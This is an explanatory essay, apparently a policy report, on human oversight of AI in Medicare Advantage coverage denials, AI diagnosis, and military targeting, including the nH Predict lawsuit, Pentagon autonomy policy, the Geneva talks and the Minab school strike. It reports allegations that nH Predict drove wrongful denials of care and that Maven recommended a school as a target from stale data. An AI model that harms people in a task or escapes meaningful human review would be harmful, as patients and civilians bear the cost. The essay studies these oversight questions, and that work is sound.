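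Many news reports repeated the plaintiffs' claim that the tool has a 90 percent error rate. Thubron explains that this figure is the share of appealed refusals that the company or an administrative law judge reversed. CBS News' *UnitedHealth uses faulty AI to deny elderly patients medically necessary coverage* reports that, according to the complaint, only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If both figures are right and apply to the same refusals, the share of wrong refusals could be anything from 0.18 to 99.98 percent. The 0.2 percent looks low beside the 18 percent in the inspector general's report, but that report covers requests for admission, while Lokken's insurer ended a stay already under way.

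The 90 percent figure also does not measure the tool's accuracy. Measuring accuracy would require comparing the predicted number of days with the number patients turned out to need.

A naviHealth spokesperson told CBS News that the tool was only a guide and that coverage decisions followed CMS criteria and the terms of the plan. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies nearly every substantive allegation but admits that someone appealed on Lokken's behalf and that the insurer did not cover his care after the refusal.

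The company's records could settle much of this. If payment nearly always ended on the predicted day, regardless of what therapists wrote in their notes, it would be hard to argue that the tool was only a guide. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealthcare to hand over a wide range of documents, according to the law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*.

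Before that, the two sides argued over whether the patients could sue. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum of Law in Support of Their Motion to Dismiss* (2024) said the patients first had to finish every stage of Medicare's appeals process. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2024) replied that appealing was futile because the company routinely issued new denials. Snowbeck's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that in February 2025 Judge John Tunheim found that no plaintiff had finished the process but excused them all, because they had suffered irreparable injury and continuing would be futile.

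Humana, which faces a similar suit in Kentucky, objected to that reasoning in *Defendants' Response to Plaintiffs' Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2025). It argued that the appeals process could hardly be futile because the plaintiffs had won some of their appeals. But a patient who wins an appeal and gets another notice three days later has gained only a few days of therapy, and must appeal again while still ill and with less energy.

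Tunheim let two claims continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because the court could decide them by asking whether the company had kept to its insurance agreements. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) sets out one way to calculate the damages. It argues that members overpaid because they paid for insurance that included a proper review of claims and got nH Predict instead. On this theory, the plaintiffs might win without proving how many refusals were wrong. On September 1, 2026, the court let UnitedHealth add a defense based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally bars court challenges to prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

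No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to request class certification and told both sides to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). Those dates may have changed, because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota told the parties in September to propose extensions (*Scheduling Order*, 2026). Georgetown Law's list of major filings, which runs to September 18, includes no ruling on class certification or the merits.

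### Disagreeing with a clinician

A patient who thinks a doctor's diagnosis is wrong has no comparable levels of appeal. The usual remedy is a second opinion. Medicare helps pay for one before surgery that isn't an emergency, and for a third opinion if the first two differ. The second doctor can't overrule the first, but the patient can choose whose advice to follow. But if both doctors use the same software, they may make the same mistake.

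Hospitals in England have introduced something closer to an urgent appeal, called Martha's Rule after a 13-year-old girl who died of sepsis in 2021. Patients and relatives who fear that someone is deteriorating can ask a separate critical care team for a rapid review without the treating doctor's agreement. A hospital could use the same arrangement when a family disputes a program's rating of a patient as low risk.

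Patients can also complain to the hospital or to the board that licenses the doctor. The board can discipline the doctor, though usually long after the treatment, but it can't discipline software because software has no license.

Malpractice suits come later still, and the patient must prove that the doctor fell below the accepted standard of care and that this caused an injury. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) points out that this standard protects doctors who follow the usual course, even when software correctly recommended something else. Doctors therefore have a legal reason to use software mainly to confirm what they would have done anyway.

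Lawsuits have the same selection problem as insurance appeals. Localio and colleagues (1991) compared hospital records with malpractice claims in New York and estimated that fewer than 2 percent of negligent injuries led to a claim. So a hospital that faces few lawsuits over its software can't conclude that the software rarely harms anyone.

In *The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (2020), the philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue that patients should be able to contest an AI diagnosis effectively. They say this requires four kinds of information: how the system uses data, what biases it may have, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and health professionals. From these they derive thirteen specific requirements.

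Ankolekar's patient with the lung nodule, for example, might learn that the system was not given her scan from two years ago, that its developers tested it on few people with her lung disease, that it often raises false alarms about small nodules, and that the radiologist saw its score before looking at the image. She could raise any of these facts with the doctor without an explanation of the model's calculations. Ploug and Holm therefore say that contestability demands less than many proposals for explainable AI do. They also deny that it would hold software to a stricter standard than doctors or make the software less accurate.

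The proposal mostly covers what patients must be told. For patients to be able to appeal, a hospital would also have to name a clinician who must reconsider the diagnosis and answer the patient's objection. Otherwise, the patient with the lung nodule would know what to dispute, but no one would be required to consider the objection.

Ploug and Holm also defend a right to refuse AI in the first place, in *The right to refuse diagnostics and treatment planning by artificial intelligence* (2020). They argue that doctors help patients form and act on their own values, that AI systems can be biased and opaque, and that patients may have rational concerns about what AI will do to society. Iñigo de Miguel Beriain (2020) accepts the right but not this basis for it, because somebody would have to judge which patients' concerns are rational. He bases it on autonomy and pluralism instead, and would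 limit it where a refusal would cause unnecessary harm, cost too much or deprive other patients of adequate care.

The limits on the right to refuse AI may end up mattering more than the right itself. A patient can easily decline a chatbot's treatment plan while a doctor is available to write one. Refusing is harder if the AI is part of the scanner, or if the hospital's doctors can no longer read scans without it. Patients also can't easily refuse an insurer's software, because they have no doctor at the company to turn to instead.

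### Appeals written by software

Language models can now do much of the work that discourages people from appealing. They can draft an appeal letter from the medical record, the plan's documents and clinical guidelines. KFF notes that companies and other groups offer such tools directly to patients, some free and some for a fee. Hospitals also use AI to prepare requests and appeals. Insurers are buying AI to process the same paperwork, and Mello and colleagues call the result an arms race.

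Easier appeals should help the patients who now give up, and they could make careless refusals expensive for insurers. At present, an insurer that wrongly refuses 1,000 requests may have to reconsider only about 115 of them. If patients appealed half of all refusals, the insurer might find it cheaper to approve more requests initially. More appeals would also make it easier to estimate the insurer's accuracy. If patients appealed half of all refusals and won 60 percent of those appeals, between 30 and 80 percent of all refusals would have been wrong, a much narrower range than the current one.

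Some tools predict which refusals an appeal is most likely to reverse. If hospitals appeal only those, the success rate of appeals will rise even if insurers' decisions haven't changed. Mello and colleagues warn that predictions based on an insurer's past behavior could also reward it for rejecting appeals. If an insurer has always rejected appeals for a certain treatment, the tool will rate new ones as unlikely to succeed. Hospitals that rely on the tool won't file them, and the insurer can go on refusing the treatment.

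Insurers may also respond to two million appeals a year by automating the answers. One model could then draft the refusal, another could draft the appeal, and the first could generate the reply, perhaps within a minute and without anyone checking on the patient. Insurers could safely let software grant appeals, as they already let it approve requests. A person should read the appeals that the software doesn't grant, including any evidence that the patient's software cites, because language models can invent studies or symptoms.

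### Harm while an appeal is pending

Speed would help, since waiting is risky or expensive for many patients. The refusals that the inspector general examined delayed care after a hospital stay by five to six days on average, according to KFF. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* reports that 17 percent of people who appealed a refusal of nursing facility care waited ten days or more. They usually wait in a hospital bed, where extra days can raise the risk of infections and falls, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care*. Many also owe the hospital a daily charge.

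A patient whose covered stay is ending has to choose between going home and being billed for further care. The first two families in the nH Predict suit paid a combined $210,000 for care, according to Thubron. A family that couldn't pay would have had to take the patient home.

One remedy is to require insurers to keep paying until the appeal is decided. Private plans must generally continue covering an approved course of treatment during an internal appeal against cutting it short. Medicare Advantage patients who appeal the end of a stay are not guaranteed coverage past the date on the notice. If the insurer had to pay until the outside reviewer decided, it would sometimes pay for a few unnecessary days, but it would have a financial reason to send the file promptly. CMS could also bar an insurer that loses an appeal from sending the patient another notice until a clinician has examined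 the patient and recorded what has changed.

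## What human control over targeting is supposed to mean

People in a building that a commander has decided to strike cannot appeal the decision, so any protection they get has to come from the attacker's duties under international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict. The most detailed of these duties are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified it, but the American and Israeli governments accept its basic rules on attacks as customary law that binds every country.

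### What the law asks of an attacker

The duty of distinction limits attacks to fighters and military objectives. A building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and if destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A building's status can change, for example when a command post becomes a clinic. Outdated data reportedly caused US forces to mistake a girls' school in Iran for a military facility and strike it, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

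Under the proportionality rule, even an attack on a lawful target is illegal if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Legality depends on what the attacker expected, so a commander who reasonably expected an empty street has not broken the rule if a bus arrives. The protocol gives no formula for weighing civilian harm against military advantage.

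Article 57 adds precautions. Attackers must:

- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid civilian harm, or at least minimize it;
- refrain from launching an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm;
- cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive;
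- warn civilians in advance unless circumstances do not permit it.

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military ones, so a crew under fire is expected to check less than a staff with a week to plan. Better tools can raise the standard. A Bloomberg News story carried by NDTV reported that some targeting experts hope software could compare each target with public sites such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person to examine. If that check takes a few seconds, a commander who skips it will struggle to argue that they did everything feasible.

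### Whether the law needs a human judge

One reading is that these duties make sense only if a person carries them out. Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a court can convict a commander but not a program. "Excessive" is a value judgment that has no unit of measurement. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, asked what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position would have expected. The duty to cancel an attack when a mistake "becomes apparent" also seems to assume that somebody is watching.

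Others read the same articles as requiring a result but not a particular method. The law professor Michael Schmitt argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons are not unlawful as such, because people could set cautious limits on civilian harm before launch and have the weapon apply them. If software verified targets more reliably than tired analysts, the duty to do everything feasible might even require commanders to use it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US government similarly argued in a 2018 white paper that automated targeting functions can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

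The two readings differ less than they seem to. The Pentagon's law of war manual says that the duties of distinction and proportionality bind people, and that weapons therefore don't have to make legal judgments. In 2019, the states that discuss these weapons in Geneva agreed that humans must keep responsibility for decisions to use them. The remaining dispute is about how long before the explosion a person may make the judgment.

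Suppose a commander launches a drone at noon to attack any tank it finds in a ten-kilometer square until six. At noon the area has no civilians and the enemy's tanks are advancing. By four, a column of refugees is on the same road as the tanks, and the tank crews are trying to surrender. A limit on civilian harm might protect the refugees if the drone can recognize them. It won't account for the surrender, which changes both the military value of the attack and whether it is lawful. The commander's judgment was sound at noon, but the facts it relied on have changed.

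The longer a weapon operates and the wider the area it covers, the less its user can judge any particular attack in advance. Current law seems to require a person to judge each attack, but it doesn't specify how many hours, square kilometers or explosions can count as one attack. Limits on time and area are a sensible way to settle this, and even governments that dislike the phrase "human control" accept some of them. The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, requires weapons to finish their engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or get further input from an operator.

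### Control, judgment and involvement

Governments and campaigners have put forward several standards for the human part in an attack, and they use similar words for rather different demands.

| Who uses it | Wording | What it applies to |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36, a British campaign group | "Meaningful human control" | Each individual attack |
| US Department of Defense | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | The design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons |
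| British Ministry of Defence | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets |
| NATO | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care", with "clear human responsibility" | The development and use of military AI |

Control is the most demanding of these nouns, because people who control a weapon can change what it does. A person can exercise judgment once, when choosing the weapon, and have no power over it afterward. Involvement might mean only that somebody took part. NATO's 2021 phrase closely follows the Pentagon's 2020 principles for AI and doesn't mention force.

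The adjectives matter as much, because "meaningful" implies a minimum that every attack must reach, while "appropriate" allows the amount to vary. The US government chose "appropriate" for that reason. According to a white paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, no fixed level of judgment suits every context, and the right level can differ even between functions of one weapon. People can exercise this judgment through broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without controlling it manually. American policy therefore doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

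The directive relies instead on procedure. Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and a slightly different group of three must approve them again before troops receive them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for an urgent military need. Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that protect bases and ships by shooting at objects such as incoming missiles. For every weapon it covers, the directive also requires realistic testing, controls that trained operators can readily understand, and technology that the relevant staff can explain and audit. These rules could be effective if the Pentagon applied them conscientiously, but they set no minimum level of human judgment that an outsider could use to show that a weapon doesn't comply.

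Nebraska's law on insurance denials has the same weakness, whereas California's lists what a reviewer has to consider. The advocacy group Article 36 has likewise become more specific about what human control requires. In a 2016 briefing paper for the group, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes argued that meaningful control needs predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information for the user about the weapon and where it will operate, a chance to intervene in time, and somebody who is accountable.

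The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also calls for meaningful human control in the title of its *Autonomous weapons* (2026), but its proposals are more concrete. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it wants a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Since 2021 it has suggested restrictions on the kinds of target, the duration and area of use, and the number of attacks, most of which an inspector could check without having to define "meaningful".

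### When a person has control

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven tried to define the phrase in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, under which people are responsible for an action if it came from a process that is their own and responds to reasons. They used this theory to derive two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing.

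Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, a commander might want to strike a building only because it is an enemy command post. If the enemy leaves overnight, software that meets the tracking condition will drop the building from its target list by morning, rather than keep recommending it because of last month's phone calls.

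Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system both understands what it can do and recognizes their own moral responsibility for its effects. An army can fail this condition even if it employs many knowledgeable people. The engineers may understand the model but not know that analysts spend only a minute on each result. The analysts know that, but may not know how often the model is wrong about buildings of this type. The commander may sign off without understanding either the model or how its results are reviewed.

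A system can meet these conditions without a person in the loop. A ship's defensive gun that automatically fires at incoming missiles over empty sea might meet both, because its designers and the ship's captain understand it and it responds to the only facts that matter there. An officer who approves every item on a list without understanding where the list came from might have no meaningful control. Under this definition, an army's signed approvals aren't enough to show meaningful control, and campaigners have a weaker case for requiring a human to approve every shot.

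The definition is harder to use as a rule, because responsiveness to reasons comes in degrees and the definition sets no threshold. Testers could change one fact at a time, for example by adding a school bus to the scene, and see whether the output changes, but somebody would have to choose which facts to test. The definition also depends on whose reasons are relevant. If a weapon responded perfectly to a commander who wanted revenge on a village, a person would be fully in control of a war crime, so legal limits are still necessary.

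Nathan Wood, a philosopher who works on military ethics, objects that people who demand meaningful human control often don't specify what it requires. This vagueness lets governments endorse the phrase together while disagreeing about actual weapons, and it makes it easy to hold software to a stricter standard than older weapons. An artillery crew that fires at coordinates from a distant observer can't see the target or recall the shell. If the crew still has meaningful control, the commander who released the drone at noon may have it too. Otherwise, the demand would rule out much of ordinary warfare.

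A vague term like "meaningful" can still be usable in law, as "excessive" and "feasible" are. Lawyers clarified those words through decades of military manuals, training and a few trials. But courts rarely examine individual strikes, so they probably won't do the same for "meaningful". The treaty or policy that adopts the word has to define it.

### Software that only recommends

Most of these standards concern weapons, and software that nominates a building as a target is not a weapon. The Department of Defense's directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems." Software could therefore choose the targets for a whole air force without the two approvals from senior officials that a drone choosing its own targets would need, provided that people passed the software's choices on to the pilots.

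In *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, criticize how officials use the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition is based on what a weapon does, but officials still apply it to drones and munitions. Software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and directs the drones could soon meet the definition without being a munition, and Bondar and Mande want it covered. They also want the US military to experiment with autonomy sooner, so they are not arguing for restraint.

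Their definition would close only part of the gap because it covers software that can select and engage targets without anyone's intervention. A program like Habsora would still fall outside it as long as a commander approves each strike, however quickly. To cover these programs, a rule would have to apply to the step between recommendation and attack. This September, diplomats in Geneva had a draft rule requiring people to review AI-identified military targets before anyone attacked them. American and Russian negotiators had it removed, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, which relays reporting by *The Washington Post*.

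The law of armed conflict covers recommendations, since Article 57 binds whoever decides on the attack, whether the tip came from a spy or a program. But decision support lacks rules on testing, training and design that apply before anyone relies on it. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, which the campaign group is named after, requires states to check whether each new "weapon, means or method of warfare" is lawful. Klaudia Klonowska, who proposed the test based on what software connects to, has argued that states should also review decision support systems under this article. That seems right for software that determines what an army attacks, but countries usually keep these reviews secret, and many carry out none.

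The EU's AI Act doesn't help either, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, whoever builds or operates them. Its preamble gives two reasons: national security is the responsibility of the member states, and international law is the more suitable framework for the use of lethal force. The second reason would be more convincing if international law had comparable requirements for human overseers. A company that sells software to hospitals for sorting emergency patients will have to design it for human oversight, but the act imposes no such duty on software sold to an army for ranking buildings. The act does apply if the army's software is later used for civilian purposes.

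### American policy in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the official procedures the armed services use to decide what to attack. It did not publish the new version, but Bloomberg News read it. According to NDTV, a new chapter on the future contrasts present systems, in which a human initiates actions, with systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of future wars and enemies' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

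That would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop", so a strike would go ahead even if the officer responsible was too busy to consider it. This will happen more often as the tempo of operations increases, and according to the doctrine, AI is expected to increase it.

The same document also warns forces not to over-rely on AI output without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for following the law. It describes exclusive reliance on AI as a serious moral and legal problem that needs clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Asked about the revision, a Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This describes current practice and doesn't contradict the chapter, which is about future use. Another official incorrectly told NOTUS that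 Directive 3000.09 itself keeps a human operator in the loop. The directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that need no operator once activated.

On June 5, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its 2023 directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set a deadline of September 3 and requires a review every year after that. IANS reported that the new version had still not been released in late September, and there was no public sign of it by early December, so the 2023 text remained the latest public version.

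The memorandum contains only hints about the replacement directive. The new directive must ensure the "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and must fit the memorandum's general policy of adopting AI faster. The memorandum doesn't repeat the phrase about appropriate human judgment, but it requires AI to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. A system could meet that definition if a person were only on the loop, or if someone corrected it after a wrongful strike.

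Congress should learn of any change to the directive before the public does. Earlier defense laws listed by the Congressional Research Service require the Pentagon to tell the defense committees within 30 days if it changes the directive and to explain why. The Pentagon must also report every year until 2029 on the autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed, and notify Congress when it waives the directive's reviews.

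The Senate's version of this year's defense bill would go beyond reporting. According to NOTUS, it would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. The planning clause is the most interesting because it would cover decision support. But the bill uses the Pentagon's flexible phrase without defining it, so the Pentagon could probably comply by describing what it already does.

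Supporters of the bill disagree with the administration about speed as much as about wording. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, told NOTUS that taking humans out of these decisions makes it easier to kill people and therefore to go to war. Huq conceded something similar about drones. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 directive as a Pentagon official, was less worried about the update because the military wants weapons that work. But he thought Congress should legislate to keep humans central to decisions on force. The bill did not appear final in early December. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that the Pentagon was still seeking legislation that month for a new command for autonomous warfare.

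Written policy also has to reach the people who build the systems. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, some of which identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI, and three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches these principles had filled three of its ten positions. Ten projects are too few to generalize from, and some were at an early stage, but the principles explicitly call for monitoring.

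### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits through its contract. Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, wanted assurances that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company had to allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude, and that Hegseth sought to label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant to guard against foreign sabotage. Anthropic sued. By early October an appeals court had upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline alongside C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026).

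Anthropic argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon maintained that people already did, so the two sides may have disagreed less about current practice than about who decides whether it changes. The government has a reasonable case for making that decision itself, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and no army wants a supplier who can switch off a system in the middle of a battle. Bondar and Mande likewise want the government to own its main battle software, partly to protect it from decisions by company bosses.

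But "any lawful use" is a weak limit when the law doesn't specify how much human judgment is required. If Congress had specified this, Anthropic would have had less reason to ask for a definition in a contract. The White House's June memorandum settles the matter in the government's favor for future suppliers. It requires agencies to ensure that no company can, without the government's approval, disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

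Anthropic's condition against fully autonomous weapons would not have covered decision support. IANS repeats an earlier *Washington Post* report that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. The condition would not have prevented this use as long as people approved the targets.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any of them can block a proposal. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

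In September an expert group finished a text that could serve as the basis for one. American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it on the last day, IANS reports. They removed the review of AI-identified targets, the requirement that weapons be predictable and reliable, and a provision on ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch noted that references to explainability and traceability also disappeared. The text still treated human control and judgment as necessary for complying with international law, but it had lost much of the guidance on how a military could provide them.

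Most governments wanted more. A resolution on autonomous weapons won the votes of 163 countries in a UN General Assembly committee on October 29, according to Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*. The ICRC described the resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument. The General Assembly decides by majority, so no country could veto the resolution, but it isn't binding. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft treaty within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028.

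The conference began on November 16 and ended early on November 21, agreeing to less than either proposal called for. Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over two years, and left open its content and whether it will be legally binding. The experts may recommend a binding protocol. According to Anews, the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, told reporters that this possibility was "not closed". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

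Other states besides Russia resisted. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, relaying *The Guardian*, reports that diplomats accused the Russian delegation of stalling in bad faith but thought the Americans were seeking a statement everyone could accept. The United States still opposed a binding treaty and had proposed a five-year process. By this account, South Korea, Japan, Turkey, Britain, France and Germany also preferred a nonbinding agreement, although other accounts describe the European positions differently. Some delegates thought existing humanitarian law was enough. More than 100 states wanted new law, and China, Iran and Ukraine were among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one.

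China's support for a ban may do little to restrict its own weapons. In a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in their effects and able to learn beyond what people expect. If a weapon must have all these features to be banned, the ban would cover almost no weapons that an army would want.

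The American delegation also told the conference that Presidents Trump and Xi had discussed human control over autonomous weapons at their summit in Shenzhen that month. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump announced the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China said AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America noted in November that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Even if both governments mean it, "involved" is the least demanding of the terms for the human role, because it would cover a general who signs a list of 500 buildings.

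States that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch pointed out in Geneva that governments can agree on a treaty in 15 months. A new treaty would not bind Russia, the United States or China unless they joined, and none of them has joined the two earlier ones. Those treaties still led many other armies to destroy their stocks. A treaty on autonomous weapons could define "meaningful human control" in a way its members would have to apply. Its drafters would have to decide whether to restore the rule about reviewing targets that AI identifies, because a treaty limited to weapons that attack on their own would not cover programs like Habsora.

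## How human review of targets has worked in practice

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. Pentagon policy requires humans to select all targets (Defense One, 2026), and commanders had approved this one. Several people had a chance to discover that the target was a school. The Pentagon has not published its own investigation, so most of what is known about those chances comes from anonymous officials.

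### An old record and a lost note

The school building once belonged to a Revolutionary Guard navy base. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. They also show that nearby watchtowers disappeared, three public entrances opened, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were painted pink and blue. According to Air Force Times, Reuters found that the school had a website and was active on social media. Anyone who compared an old image with a recent one could have seen that the site had changed, and a short internet search would probably have shown that the building was now a school.

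The US military's official record of the site never changed. The record was in the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which holds the national lists of targets and of places that forces must not strike. The database dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. Auditors said in 2020 that it had "long-standing deficiencies", and its partly automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026).

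In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool that was not connected to MIDB. The remark never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times in the following years, but none of them updated the database either. The analyst did a reviewer's job but, like Ofqual's advisers, had no power to change the result.

Such records would have been hard to fix at the last minute. When relations with North Korea deteriorated in 2017, the Pentagon set out to update several thousand old records of targets there. The Los Angeles Times reports that updating the critical ones took more than a year, even with satellites assigned to the job.

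Commanders may have known that the Iranian records were old. Cohen reports in the CNN story *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence about potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The warnings, with instructions to verify the intelligence again, appeared in the software that staff used to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

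A commander who read such a warning would have learned that the record was old, but not that the building was a school. That was still reason enough to order a new image and hold the target back until someone had compared the two images. But if a large share of the Iranian records had the same warning, checking them all would have meant shrinking or postponing the opening attack, and a warning that appears on nearly every record is easy to ignore.

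### Maven and the compressed schedule

The Minab site then went into the Maven Smart System, software that the US military uses to plan and coordinate operations. The system came out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to bring AI to its forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after employee protests, and the data company Palantir took its place, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data, such as radar signals and drone images, into one picture. It also identifies which unit is best placed to hit a target and suggests weapons and routes, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in a talk described in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

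Planners at US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, wanted to paralyze Iran's forces before they could respond, and the Revolutionary Guard's navy was high on their list. The school was labeled in Maven as one of the navy's facilities, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day, which would have been sensible if the label had been right. A reviewer at this stage could have seen that the target suited the plan and matched the official database, but both facts depended on the same old entry. The live data around it on the screen may also have made the entry look more current than it was.

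Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. It isn't clear why they expected this. Psychologists study two kinds of automation bias: people accept a bad recommendation, or they miss a problem because the machine gave no alert. If reviewers believed that Maven checked the age of its data, they would have taken the lack of an alert as a sign that the data was current, even though Maven had not checked it.

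The schedule made this worse. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming assault, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Preparing lists of proposed targets and checking how they fit an operation's objectives used to take staff hours. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes, the Los Angeles Times reports. Planners could have used the time saved to check the targets, but the order to strike so many places at once left less time to finalize them.

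### Checks that commanders could skip

Under American doctrine, a commander with a finished target list may order "target vetting", in which officials assess the intelligence behind each target, including new images and any disagreement about what the place is. In Minab's case, vetting could have turned up both the playground and the analyst's remark. Vetting is optional, but one former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that skipping it for the opening day of a war would be "unthinkable". Centcom vetted targets before the attack on Iran, but it is unclear whether the school was among them.

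According to Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reviewers normally check targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike and send anything odd for analysis by software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. It isn't known whether anyone requested this analysis for Minab. A reviewer who saw only a recent image of the compound, labeled as military, might not have been suspicious even if it showed signs of soccer, since soldiers also play it. The new wall and entrances were much easier to notice when compared with an older image.

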